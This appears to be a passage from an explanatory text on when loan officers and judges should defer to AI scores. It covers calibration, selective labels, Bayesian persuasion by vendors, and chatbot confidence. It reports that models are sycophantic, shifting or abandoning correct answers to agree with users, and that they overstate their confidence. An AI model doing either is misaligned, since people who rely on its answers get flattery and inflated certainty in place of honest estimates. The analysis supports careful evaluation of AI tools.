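A low p-value shows that an officer has residual information, but not that the information is worth having. Its worth is the marginal value of her reading. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate this value from records. They train one model to predict the outcome from the AI score and the reading, and another to predict it from the score alone. They then compare the average payoffs from taking the best decision according to each model. A lender should make this comparison on cases the models haven't seen, because a model tested on its own training data can appear to find value in pure noise.

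The same measure can estimate what an AI adds to a person's judgment. Guo and colleagues built two AIs that predicted house prices about equally well, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so it had more to add. They estimated its added value at 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other. When 421 people revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction, this AI reduced their errors by 6.2 points and the other by 6.0. When the screen highlighted the features that contained the additional information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. People may therefore gain only a small part of the value that a signal could add.

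The same method can show which facts a person or an AI has overlooked. In data on people and an AI judging whether videos were deepfakes, Guo and colleagues found that knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the humans' judgements more than the AI's. In a separate test on chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports added information to each of five AI models.

For a yes-or-no decision, a lender can calculate the value by counting. It only needs the cases in which the reading moves the probability to the other side of the action threshold:

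$$\text{value per application} = \text{share of decisions changed} \times \text{average gain per change}$$

The gain from a change is $(B + C)\,|\pi(s,r) - t|$, the same formula as for the loss from an override. The reading adds too little to matter if this gain is not worth the effort of producing it.

Suppose the lender gains $100 on a good loan and loses $100 on a bad one. Beth's signs change 16 decisions in 100, all of them approvals of applicants with a low score and a good sign. Each change gains $12.50 on average, so her reading is worth $2 per application. If she costs $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each application, her reading costs $2.50 per application, which is more than it gains, although it would pass any of the tests above.

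But the lender would do better to keep her and have her read only the 40 applications with a score of 30%, because her signs never change the decision on those with a score of 90%. Each of these 40 readings is worth $5 and still costs $2.50.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every test above. Suppose Beth makes the best use of her signs, so she refuses only the 24 applicants with a low score and a bad sign. The lender then has outcomes for the 16 low-score applicants with a good sign, but none for those with a bad sign to compare them with. It would also see that 56% of the approved applicants with a score of 30% repaid, and might wrongly conclude that the AI's low scores are too low.

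The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. At the lender with equal stakes, only one in eight of the applicants Beth refuses would repay, so each of these loans would lose $75 on average. Courts can't reasonably release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but they can sometimes learn from differences between judges.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

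A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess risk equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. Judges received cases more or less at random within a shift, so the defendants below any given risk score were similar from one judge to the next. Some judges released nearly all of these defendants, so the misconduct rate among those they released is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers looked at how misconduct varied with the judges' release rates and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.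 Without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

They found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. They assume that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required.

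A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still have useful evidence that it lacks, but use it badly. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the information the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they were using must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that their additional evidence was mostly noise.

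The judges usually decided from a report before the hearing, so most of the evidence the algorithm lacked was in that report. It included details of the charges, the defendant's address and notes on things such as mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became stricter with other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

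Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. A person's willingness to override is therefore poor evidence that they know something the AI doesn't.

### Loan officers with a half-hour interview

The loan officers studied by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* had a better chance to learn something new. They worked for an online lender to small businesses in China, whose AI used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The lender had previously let the AI decide alone, but brought officers back after a cap on interest rates led the AI to reject too many applicants.

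The researchers could analyse about 18,500 of the 28,137 loans approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers' decisions earned more on 52% of the loans, but a few very bad results pulled their average down.

The interviews seem to have given the officers useful information. Their profits were higher relative to the AI's when their notes mentioned that the applicant's family would support them, explained a lawsuit, or discussed the firm's suppliers and customers. For example, one applicant with a pending case was the plaintiff, and another's son was willing to help pay the interest. Family support was associated with an improvement of about 0.9% of the amount lent.

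The officers' results were worse by about 1% of the amount lent when they came from the same town as the borrower, and by 1.4% when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, which makes an application harder to assess. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans. After that, the benefit of information from the interviews mostly grew and the harm from hometown ties shrank, but complicated applications hurt results more than before.

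The comparison with the AI is much less reliable than these patterns. If the lender had followed the AI, it would not have made most of these loans. Chen and colleagues calculate the AI's profit as if the loans had been made on the terms it suggested, including an average interest rate of 18.2%, compared with the officers' 14.5%. Some borrowers might have rejected the higher rate. The study also contains no loans that the officers refused, so it is better evidence about when officers add something than about whether they should have overruled the AI's refusals.

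An earlier field experiment on credit between businesses, by Costello, Down and Mehta, is more favourable to human judgement. As Chen and colleagues describe it, all the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and half got more freedom to depart from them. Credit risk fell more on average in that half, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom an automated system probably has less information.

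### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no residual information may have had too little data. In the emergency department study, the doctors clearly passed the test with 1,000 pairs. With 100 pairs, the p-value was 0.061, so they would have failed at the usual 5% level. Only 6 of those 100 pairs were informative.

The loan officer faces the same problem. Suppose Beth's signs are right only 60% of the time, and the lender has outcomes for 40 applicants with a score of 30%. About 39% of those with a good sign should repay, compared with 22% of those with a bad one. A standard test would detect this difference only about one time in five, and the lender would need about 230 such applicants to detect it four times in five. If it stopped testing after 40 and ignored Beth, it would also ignore her for applicants with scores between 40% and 60%, where even signs this weak should determine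 the decision.

To show that a reading adds too little, a lender should therefore use the highest value of $c$ within the margin of error. If the reading would change almost no decisions even at that value, the lender can safely ignore the reading. If it would change many, the lender needs more data.

Testing officers one by one also takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge, yet they say their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performed. They could estimate that about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, but couldn't reliably tell which ones. An employer with a few dozen outcomes per officer is unlikely to learn this way which officers are like Anna and which are like Beth, though it can still test the officers as a group.

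Valuable evidence is easiest to miss when it concerns only a few cases. Suppose one in 200 applicants with a score of 90% has a forged payslip and will certainly default. An officer always spots the forgery and gives these applicants a bad reading, but she also gives bad readings to one in five of the others for no good reason. Then 88% of the applicants with a bad reading will repay, compared with 90% of those with a good one. The lender would need roughly 10,000 files to have a good chance of detecting that gap.

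The lender would need far fewer files if the officer had written down her reasons. About five in 1,000 files would be marked "forged payslip", and all five applicants would default. If the forged payslips made no difference, the chance of all five defaulting would be one in 100,000. The lender could then ignore the officer's general impressions but let her refuse a loan whenever she finds a forgery. At the bank that loses $300 on a bad loan, this would save about $1,500 per 1,000 applications.

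## Checking the AI's probability against its record and your stakes

A loan officer with nothing to add about an applicant still needs to know how often past applicants with the same AI score repaid. Suppose her bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and the AI score is 90%. If 90% of past applicants with that score repaid, she should approve the loan. If only 70% did, she should refuse it, even though the applicant, the score and her own evidence are the same in both cases. By the no-residual result, she should ignore her own reading and act on $\pi(s)$, the probability of repayment given the score. But the result doesn't give the value of $\pi(s)$, and she can't work it out from the score alone.

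### Where knowledge about the AI comes from

The most useful source is the AI's track record at her own bank. The bank can count how many past applicants with a score near 90% repaid, but it needs a fair number of them. If 35 out of 50 repaid, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, so the bank can't rule out that approving is right. If 140 out of 200 repaid, the range is 63% to 76%, so the bank can rule that out. Because of the selective labels problem, a bank that has always refused applicants with scores below 80% can't check those scores at all.

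A bank that has just bought its AI has no record to check and must rely on tests by others, preferably people with no stake in the result. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions that one of the researchers had written and kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. Independent tests are hard for a vendor to game, but they rarely match the buyer's task. These questions were about arithmetic, spatial puzzles, the wording of books and facts that nobody could look up, so the results are little help in judging an AI's predictions about loans.

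The bank should also look at similar cases, because a score can be right on average and wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 90% and 900 of them repay. If 100 of the applicants are self-employed and only 70 of those repay, the rate for everyone else is 92%. The bank with the 80% threshold should then refuse the self-employed and lend to the others. An officer who knows this technically has residual information, even if she learned it from the bank's own records. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. If the bank had seen only ten self-employed applicants and seven had repaid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

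### Recalibrating the score

A loan officer should correct a miscalibrated score before comparing it with her threshold. If her bank gains 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, she would expect it to gain an average of 0.5 on each loan with a repayment score of 90%. If only 70% of those applicants repay, the bank would lose an average of 0.5 per loan.

A bank with plenty of records can do this for each band of scores, replacing the score with the share who repaid. With fewer records it can fit a curve. A common choice is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by the same number $T$:

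$$\log \text{odds}(\text{new score}) = \frac{\log \text{odds}(\text{old score})}{T}$$

Turning 90% into 70% takes a $T$ of about 2.6, which also turns 60% into 54% and 99% into 85%. If the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, its threshold for relying on the AI alone rises to a raw score of about 97%. The bank should choose $T$ using cases the AI didn't see in training.

Temperature scaling can only correct scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. It leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it can't help if applicants with that score have started to default more often, for instance in a recession.

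### When calibrated scores are not enough

Calibration is meant to tell people how far to trust a prediction. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that it can fail at this for people who combine the AI's confidence with their own. Here is an example with 400 applicants and a threshold of 50%:

| AI score | Officer's view | Applicants | Repaid |
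|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | favourable | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | favourable | 100 | 45 |
| 60% | unfavourable | 100 | 75 |
| 20% | unfavourable | 100 | 20 |

The AI is calibrated, since 120 of the 200 applicants with a score of 60% repay. The officer's judgement is also sound on average, because 68% of the applicants she likes repay, compared with 48% of the others. But at a score of 60% she should refuse the applicants she likes and approve those she doesn't. That could happen if she and the AI both give too much credit for a polished application, because the polished applicants would have weaker finances than others with the same score.

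Few officers would discover this rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person's decisions are monotone, meaning that higher confidence, whether the AI's or her own, never makes her less willing to approve. The best monotone rule here approves everyone with a score of 60% or more and makes 290 correct decisions, while the best possible rule makes 300. They prove that there are infinitely many such situations, even with a perfectly calibrated AI and a person whose confidence rises with the true probability.

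Someone who defers entirely avoids this problem. She needs only the simple threshold, which here also gives 290 correct decisions. She misses the other ten because her own view still contains some information, though it points the opposite way from what she would expect. If it contained none, the conflict could not arise.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose making the score "human-aligned", which here means consistent with the person's confidence and doesn't refer to the AI's values. One way is to calibrate the score separately for each level of her confidence, a form of multicalibration. The screen would then show 45% for the applicants she likes and 75% for the others, instead of 60% for both. If this calibration is exact, the new score meets the no-residual condition, so she should defer to it. However, the system needs to know her confidence before it can show a score, and it needs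 enough past cases for every combination of confidence and score.

The same paper covers 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans who had an AI's help with four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or recognising a city from a photograph. People did better with the AI than without it in all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where its confidence was also best aligned with theirs. Four tasks are too few to show that this alignment was the reason they did better than the AI.

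Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) deliberately varied the alignment in a follow-up experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, most of whom guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The players saw 21 of the cards and guessed, then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated in all three main groups, and only the choice of visible cards differed. In the worst-aligned group, for any given AI probability, players tended to see more red cards when the pile contained fewer of them.

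Players whose first guess was wrong corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. The researchers then used the records of 302 other players to recalibrate the AI for the worst-aligned group. This raised the share of correct final guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence of improvement was weak for players whose first guess was wrong.

The theorem explains little of the 15-point gap. The best monotone rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group, so most of the gap arose because players fell further short of that rule when the alignment was poor. Multicalibration alone is therefore unlikely to help a lender much.

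### A recommendation built on other stakes

The bank with the 80% threshold loses four times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one, so it can lose money by following software that recommends approval for any score above 50%, a threshold based on someone else's stakes. If the scores are exactly right, six of ten applicants with a score of 60% repay and four default. Measured in units of the gain on one good loan, the bank gains 6 and loses 16, an average loss of 1 per loan.

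The bank can fix this by applying its own threshold to the score, but only if it can see the score. Suppose it sees only "approve", and the scores behind that recommendation are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The average chance of repayment is then 75%, below the bank's 80% threshold, so it should refuse everyone the software recommends. If it could see the scores, it would lend to the two-fifths of these applicants who score above 80% and gain an average of 0.5 per loan. A vendor that earns a fee per loan could have chosen the low cut-off on purpose.

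### Whether to make another check first

Even if the officer has no residual information now, she might gain some by calling the applicant's employer. If she defers before considering the call, she may be deferring too soon.

Suppose the call, like Beth's signs, is right 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's. With equal stakes, if she decides by a score of 55%, she will be right 55% of the time. A good report raises the probability to 79% and a bad one lowers it to 29%, so she should follow the report, which makes her right 75% of the time. If she gains or loses $100 on each loan, the call is worth $20. At a score of 90%, the call is worth nothing, because even a bad report leaves the probability at 75%.

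The value of the call depends on the stakes. If the bank gains $100 on a good loan and loses $400 on a bad one, the call is worth nothing at a score of 55%, because even a good report leaves the probability just below the 80% threshold for lending. At 90%, the call is worth $7.50, because a bad report would lead the bank to refuse the loan. Its value peaks at $40 when the score is exactly 80%. Checks are therefore worth most near the action threshold rather than where the AI is least certain.

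The officer should recalibrate the AI's score before deciding whether to call. If scores of 90% really mean 70%, then with equal stakes a bad report lowers the probability to 44% and should change her decision. An overconfident AI can therefore make a useful check seem pointless. People may also look less carefully once they have seen a score, which makes the check less useful.

### Preferences the AI can't find in the file

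An AI might one day have all the information the officer has about an applicant, but someone would still have to tell it how much risk her bank wants to take. Preferences are private information too, and they can still matter when a person's factual information adds nothing to the AI's. For a loan, facts and preferences are easy to separate because the AI supplies the probability and the bank supplies the threshold. Other choices can't be divided this way. Someone deciding how much to give to a charity needs an amount rather than a probability, and the right amount depends on how generous they are.

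In the delegation model of *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the best action is the sum of two numbers: the facts of the situation, such as how effective the charity is, and the person's own taste $\theta$, measured from the average. The loss is the squared distance from the best action. A person who acts without studying the facts has an expected loss of $\sigma^2$, which measures how much the facts vary. One who studies them pays a cost $c$ and then chooses perfectly. One who delegates gets an action that fits the facts and the average taste, plus the AI's bias $b$. If the bias averages out to zero across situations, delegating is the best choice only when

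$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \theta^2 < \min(\sigma^2, c)$$

People with unusual tastes should therefore delegate less, however well the AI understands the facts. But they may misjudge the left-hand side by thinking that the AI chooses more like people in general than it does ("anthropomorphic projection" in the paper) or more like themselves than it does ("self-projection"). If someone expects the AI to share a fraction $\rho$ of their taste, they will expect a loss of $(1-\rho)^2\theta^2$ from delegating, when the actual loss is $\theta^2$.

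With an unbiased AI and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a person whose taste is 1.2 away from the average loses 1.44 by delegating, so they should never do it. With $\rho = 0.4$, they perceive this loss as only 0.52 and will delegate whenever the effort of studying the facts exceeds that. A person at 1.7 would lose even more by delegating, but they perceive the loss as 1.04, so they keep the decision and lose at most 1. The person with the more unusual taste can therefore end up better off.

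Improving an AI can also do harm in this model. When an AI is badly biased, someone who underestimates the bias may still see enough of it to decide not to delegate. If the bias shrinks a little, they may start to delegate even though acting alone would still be better.

To measure these mistakes, the researchers asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, would choose on average for a user it knew nothing about. One choice was how much of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. People bet 32 on average and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. When the choice was how much of 100 tokens to give a stranger, people gave 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. For all nine choices, the average prediction was much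 closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

People also expected the AI's choices to resemble their own. On most problems, a person who chose 10 tokens more than average predicted 3 to 5 tokens more for the AI. Frequent AI users were no more accurate than others. In a second experiment, people projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but predicted the average human choice much better.

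The study measured what people believe about the AI. Its theoretical model predicts that they hand over too many decisions, but the study didn't test this. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may choose more as people expect. Self-projection, the assumption that the AI chooses as you would, seems likely to last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI. Users can reduce the mismatch by telling the AI what they want, but those who think it already shares their preferences have little reason to do so.

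### How far to trust a chatbot's stated confidence

Many people now get their probabilities by asking a chatbot how sure it is. The number it gives is generated text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people talk when they are confident, not how often they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the models so that their answers followed this signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This adjustment requires access to a model's inner workings, which users of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

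The probabilities that AI models state are too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Their stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same tests, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

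The size of the error depends on how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models stated 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. The errors were largest for weak models on a hard exam. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports models that got 16% to 29% of ten-choice questions right and stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A single correction, such as subtracting ten points from the chatbot's stated probability, would therefore be wrong for most questions.

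A user also can't simply pick the most accurate or the newest model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time gets 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five did worse than the guesser. One of Google's most recent models in the test came last, behind the company's older ones. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that always claimed to be certain and was right 90% of the time would score 0.10 and beat all 15, despite being overconfident.

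An AI's stated probabilities are least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where a user has no record to check them against. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry for which it rated its chance of settling them at 50% or more. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

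Part of that gap may come from letting the model choose the problems, since those it finds promising will include many whose chances it has overestimated. A mathematician could still use the model's ratings to decide where to start, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. But the ratings could not have been corrected with temperature scaling, which never moves a probability from above 50% to below it. Correcting them would take a record of similar attempts, and nine successes are very few to work from.

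Even a good record can go out of date. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's calibration may not carry over to specialised fields and can change when the company updates the model. A bank that uses a chatbot should therefore note which version gave each score and check calibration again after every update.

### Answers that lean towards the user

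A chatbot's answer can also depend on what the user has already said. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with a user's apparent beliefs at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites measurements from 2025 in which models were sycophantic in 58% of medical and mathematical cases. In 15% of cases, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed.

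If an AI shifts its estimate toward the user's opinion, someone who knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't will lose the benefit of deferring. Suppose a loan officer like Anna, whose impressions only add noise to the AI's estimate, tells a chatbot that an applicant looks weak and then asks for the chance of repayment. If her threshold for approval is 50% and her remark lowers the answer from 60% to 45%, she will refuse a loan she should have approved. She will probably also feel more confident, because the AI seems to agree with her.

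But a model shouldn't ignore everything its user says. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often move towards a claim whether or not it is the user's own, and that they agree more often with a source that seems reliable than with a user who contradicts it. On this view, sycophancy comes from a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information, and the fault is in giving a claim more weight than it deserves as evidence. Training a model to resist its users could therefore also make it less responsive to facts. If the officer writes that the payslip is forged, the probability should fall. A bad feeling about the applicant should lower it only as far as her bad feelings have predicted defaults in the past.

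*BASIL* (2025) measures the problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and calculating how far the change departs from Bayes' rule. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) put a wrong opinion before each exam question. A bank could run a similar test on its own chatbot, simpler than *BASIL*'s, by submitting the same applications with a favourable remark, an unfavourable one and none, and comparing the scores. Until it has done so, its officers should ask for the probability first and leave their own opinions out of the prompt.

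## Finding out who designed the signal and what they want

A lender with good records can correct an AI's scores for unintended errors. But the company that sells the AI can also influence decisions deliberately, because it chooses what the loan officer sees on her screen. If it earns a fee for every approved loan, it has a reason to show her whatever leads to more approvals. Economists call this choice of what to show information design, or Bayesian persuasion.

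Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, found that a designer can often gain in this way from a rational person who knows exactly what the designer is doing. The person may be right to follow the signal and still gain nothing from it.

### Right to follow, but worth nothing

Their model has four steps:

1. The designer and the receiver start with the same prior.
2. The designer chooses a signal, which is a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state of the world.
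3. The receiver learns both the rule and the message. The designer cannot alter or hide the message.
4. The receiver updates her prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must by law report the result. The judge would acquit everyone if he investigated nothing, and convict 30% if he found out the whole truth. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows 70% are innocent.

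The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants would repay, the vendor can tell which ones, and the two kinds of error cost the lender the same, so the lender's action threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. The vendor recommends approving all 40 good applicants and 40 of the 60 bad ones, and denying the other 20. Half of the 80 applicants recommended for approval would repay, so approving them is as good as denying them, and none of the other 20 would repay. The lender therefore can't do better than follow every recommendation.

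If it does, it makes 60 correct decisions out of 100, and the vendor collects 80 fees instead of none. It would also make 60 by denying everyone without looking at the software, and 100 if the vendor told it everything.

The vendor can't go further, because each recommendation has to meet an obedience condition:

$$P(\text{repay} \mid \text{"approve"}) \geq t \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{repay} \mid \text{"deny"}) \leq t$$

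where $t$ is the lender's action threshold. If the vendor recommended 50 of the 60 bad applicants, only 40 of 90, or 44%, would repay. A lender who knew this would deny them all. With a prior $\mu$ below the threshold, the largest share of approvals the vendor can get is $\mu/t$, which here is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

At the 80% limit, the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting an applicant after an "approve", and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the designer prefers. This assumption matters little, because the vendor could recommend one fewer bad applicant. The lender would then strictly prefer to follow the recommendation and would make 61 correct decisions.

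A stricter lender gets more accurate recommendations but no more value from them. For the bank that gains $100 on a good loan and loses $300 on a bad one, the threshold is 75%, so the vendor can get only about 53 approvals, 40 good and 13 bad. The vendor's recommendations are now right 87% of the time. But the bank gains $4,000 on the good loans and loses $4,000 on the bad ones, the same result as if it lent to nobody.

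A numerical score is no protection by itself. The vendor could replace "approve" with a score of 50% and "deny" with a score of 0%, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule requires only that the designer make the receiver's probabilities average out to the prior. They also show that the designer never needs more than a recommendation for each action, since merging all the messages that lead to the same action doesn't change what anyone does.

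The no-residual result therefore covers only what the officer should do with a signal she already has, which in this case is to follow the vendor. It doesn't establish whether her employer benefits from having the signal. If the software costs anything, the lender should cancel the contract and deny everyone.

Deference becomes harmful when the lender is wrong about how the vendor designed the signal. If the vendor recommends approval for all 100 applicants and the lender believes the recommendations are accurate, the lender makes 40 correct decisions, 20 fewer than it would with no software. A small error can also hurt the lender. If it believes the vendor recommends approval for 40 of the bad applicants when the vendor actually recommends 50, it makes 50 correct decisions, 10 fewer than with no software.

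### How far the designer's interests differ

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a designer may reveal either more or less as its interests move closer to the receiver's. When a lender lowers its approval threshold from 75% to 50%, it moves closer to the vendor, which wants as many approvals as possible. The vendor then recommends 40 bad applicants instead of 13, because a less informative recommendation is now enough to get an applicant approved.

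"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a lobbyist who can pay for a public study of the facts to influence a politician. The politician wants to set the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist prefers a more extreme one. The lobbyist does best to pay for a study that reveals everything if his preferred policy moves more than half as far as the politician's when the facts change, and for no study if it moves less than half as far. How extreme his position is makes no difference. So a vendor that always wants somewhat larger loans than the lender does, but agrees about which applicants can carry more debt, is a better source than one that doesn't care who can repay.

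Some designers hold information back for the receiver's good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes a financial adviser who cares about long-term returns and an investor who looks only at the short term. With full information, the investor picks a stock with good long-term returns a third of the time, because he prefers stocks that rise quickly and then fall. If the adviser gives him only a recommendation, the investor picks one with good long-term returns five times in nine. An employer may likewise give its officers a less detailed AI score to help them decide better. Withheld information is a reason to ask about the designer's motives, but it doesn't prove they are bad.

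### When nothing holds the designer to the rule

So far the vendor has had to follow its own rule. Suppose instead that it can decide what to recommend after looking at each applicant. It earns a fee for any approval, so it will always recommend approval. A lender who understands this will learn nothing from the recommendation and will deny everyone. The vendor then earns nothing, and the lender still makes 60 correct decisions.

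Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, a term from a line of work that began with a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The sender can send any message at no cost, whatever he knows. Dughmi and Xu describe cheap talk as the counterpart of persuasion for a sender who can't commit to a policy for revealing information.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides partly agree. Suppose AI scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the lender wants to approve applicants above 50%. The vendor bears part of the losses, so it wants to approve only those above 30%. It recommends approval above 30% and denial below. The applicants it recommends have a 65% chance of repaying on average and the others have 15%, so the lender follows both recommendations. The vendor has no reason to lie, because it gets the decision it wants on every applicant. The lender is right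 71% of the time, compared with 50% without the vendor and 75% with the full scores.

Whether software is closer to a commitment or to cheap talk depends on who can change it and who would notice. A fixed version of a model that the vendor has already installed applies the same rule to everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow list other sources of commitment, such as laws, contracts and the advance registration of drug trials. According to Dughmi and Xu, commitment can also arise from repeated dealings, when a sender must weigh immediate gains against later credibility. A vendor that can update its software every night without telling anyone has made no commitment, and only its reputation restrains it.

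Commitment can help the designer more than the receiver. In the loan example, it raises the vendor's approvals from none to 80, while the lender still makes 60 correct decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer who can commit always gains at least as much as one who can't, so 80 approvals is the most any vendor could get from a rational lender with a threshold of 50%.

### What the officer knows and the vendor doesn't

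The lender in these examples had no evidence of its own. Private evidence makes the designer's task harder, because a recommendation that persuades an officer who has seen a good sign may not persuade one who has seen a bad sign. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more information would help the judge under the designer's best signal, since she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts.

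The table shows what the vendor can achieve with each of three officers. The first has no evidence, the second has a private sign that is right 60% of the time, and the third is Beth, whose signs are right 75% of the time. The signs are independent of the recommendation given the outcome. The vendor knows how accurate each officer is but can't see her signs.

| Officer's private sign | Approvals the vendor can get | Correct decisions without the vendor | Correct decisions with the vendor |
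|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Right 60% of the time | 67 | 60 | 73 |
| Right 75% of the time | 56 | 75 | 75 |

For the second officer, a bad sign would lower a 50% chance of repayment to 40%, and she would deny the loan. To prevent this, the vendor recommends only 27 bad applicants. Then 60% of the applicants it recommends repay, and even those with a bad sign have a 50% chance of repaying, so she follows every recommendation. Her sign is too weak to help her when she decides alone, and she never acts on it when she has the software. But she still makes 13 more correct decisions because having the sign forces the vendor to be more honest.

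Beth gains nothing from the vendor. For her to approve recommended applicants despite a bad sign, they would need a 75% chance of repaying, which would get the vendor only 53 approvals. The vendor does slightly better with two grades of recommendation. It marks 30 applicants as "strong", of whom 75% repay, and 70 as "possible", of whom 25% repay. Beth approves all the strong applicants and the possible ones with a good sign. She is right about 75 of the 100 applicants, the same as without the software.

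These results depend on what the vendor knows about the officer. If it designs the recommendations for someone with no evidence and Beth receives them, she approves only applicants with both a recommendation and a good sign, and makes 80 correct decisions. If the vendor can see an officer's sign first, it can adjust its recommendation to match. The second officer then goes back to approving 80 applicants and making 60 correct decisions. Systems that ask for the user's own judgement first, for example to fit the AI's confidence to hers, are therefore safe only if the designer wants what the user wants.

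An officer's private evidence doesn't limit the vendor if it is only a noisy copy of the recommendation she has already seen. Beth's signs add to what the vendor shows her, even though they would add nothing to what it knows. So a lender that tests its officers for residual information should test them against the output they actually see.

### Misleading within the limits of a calibration test

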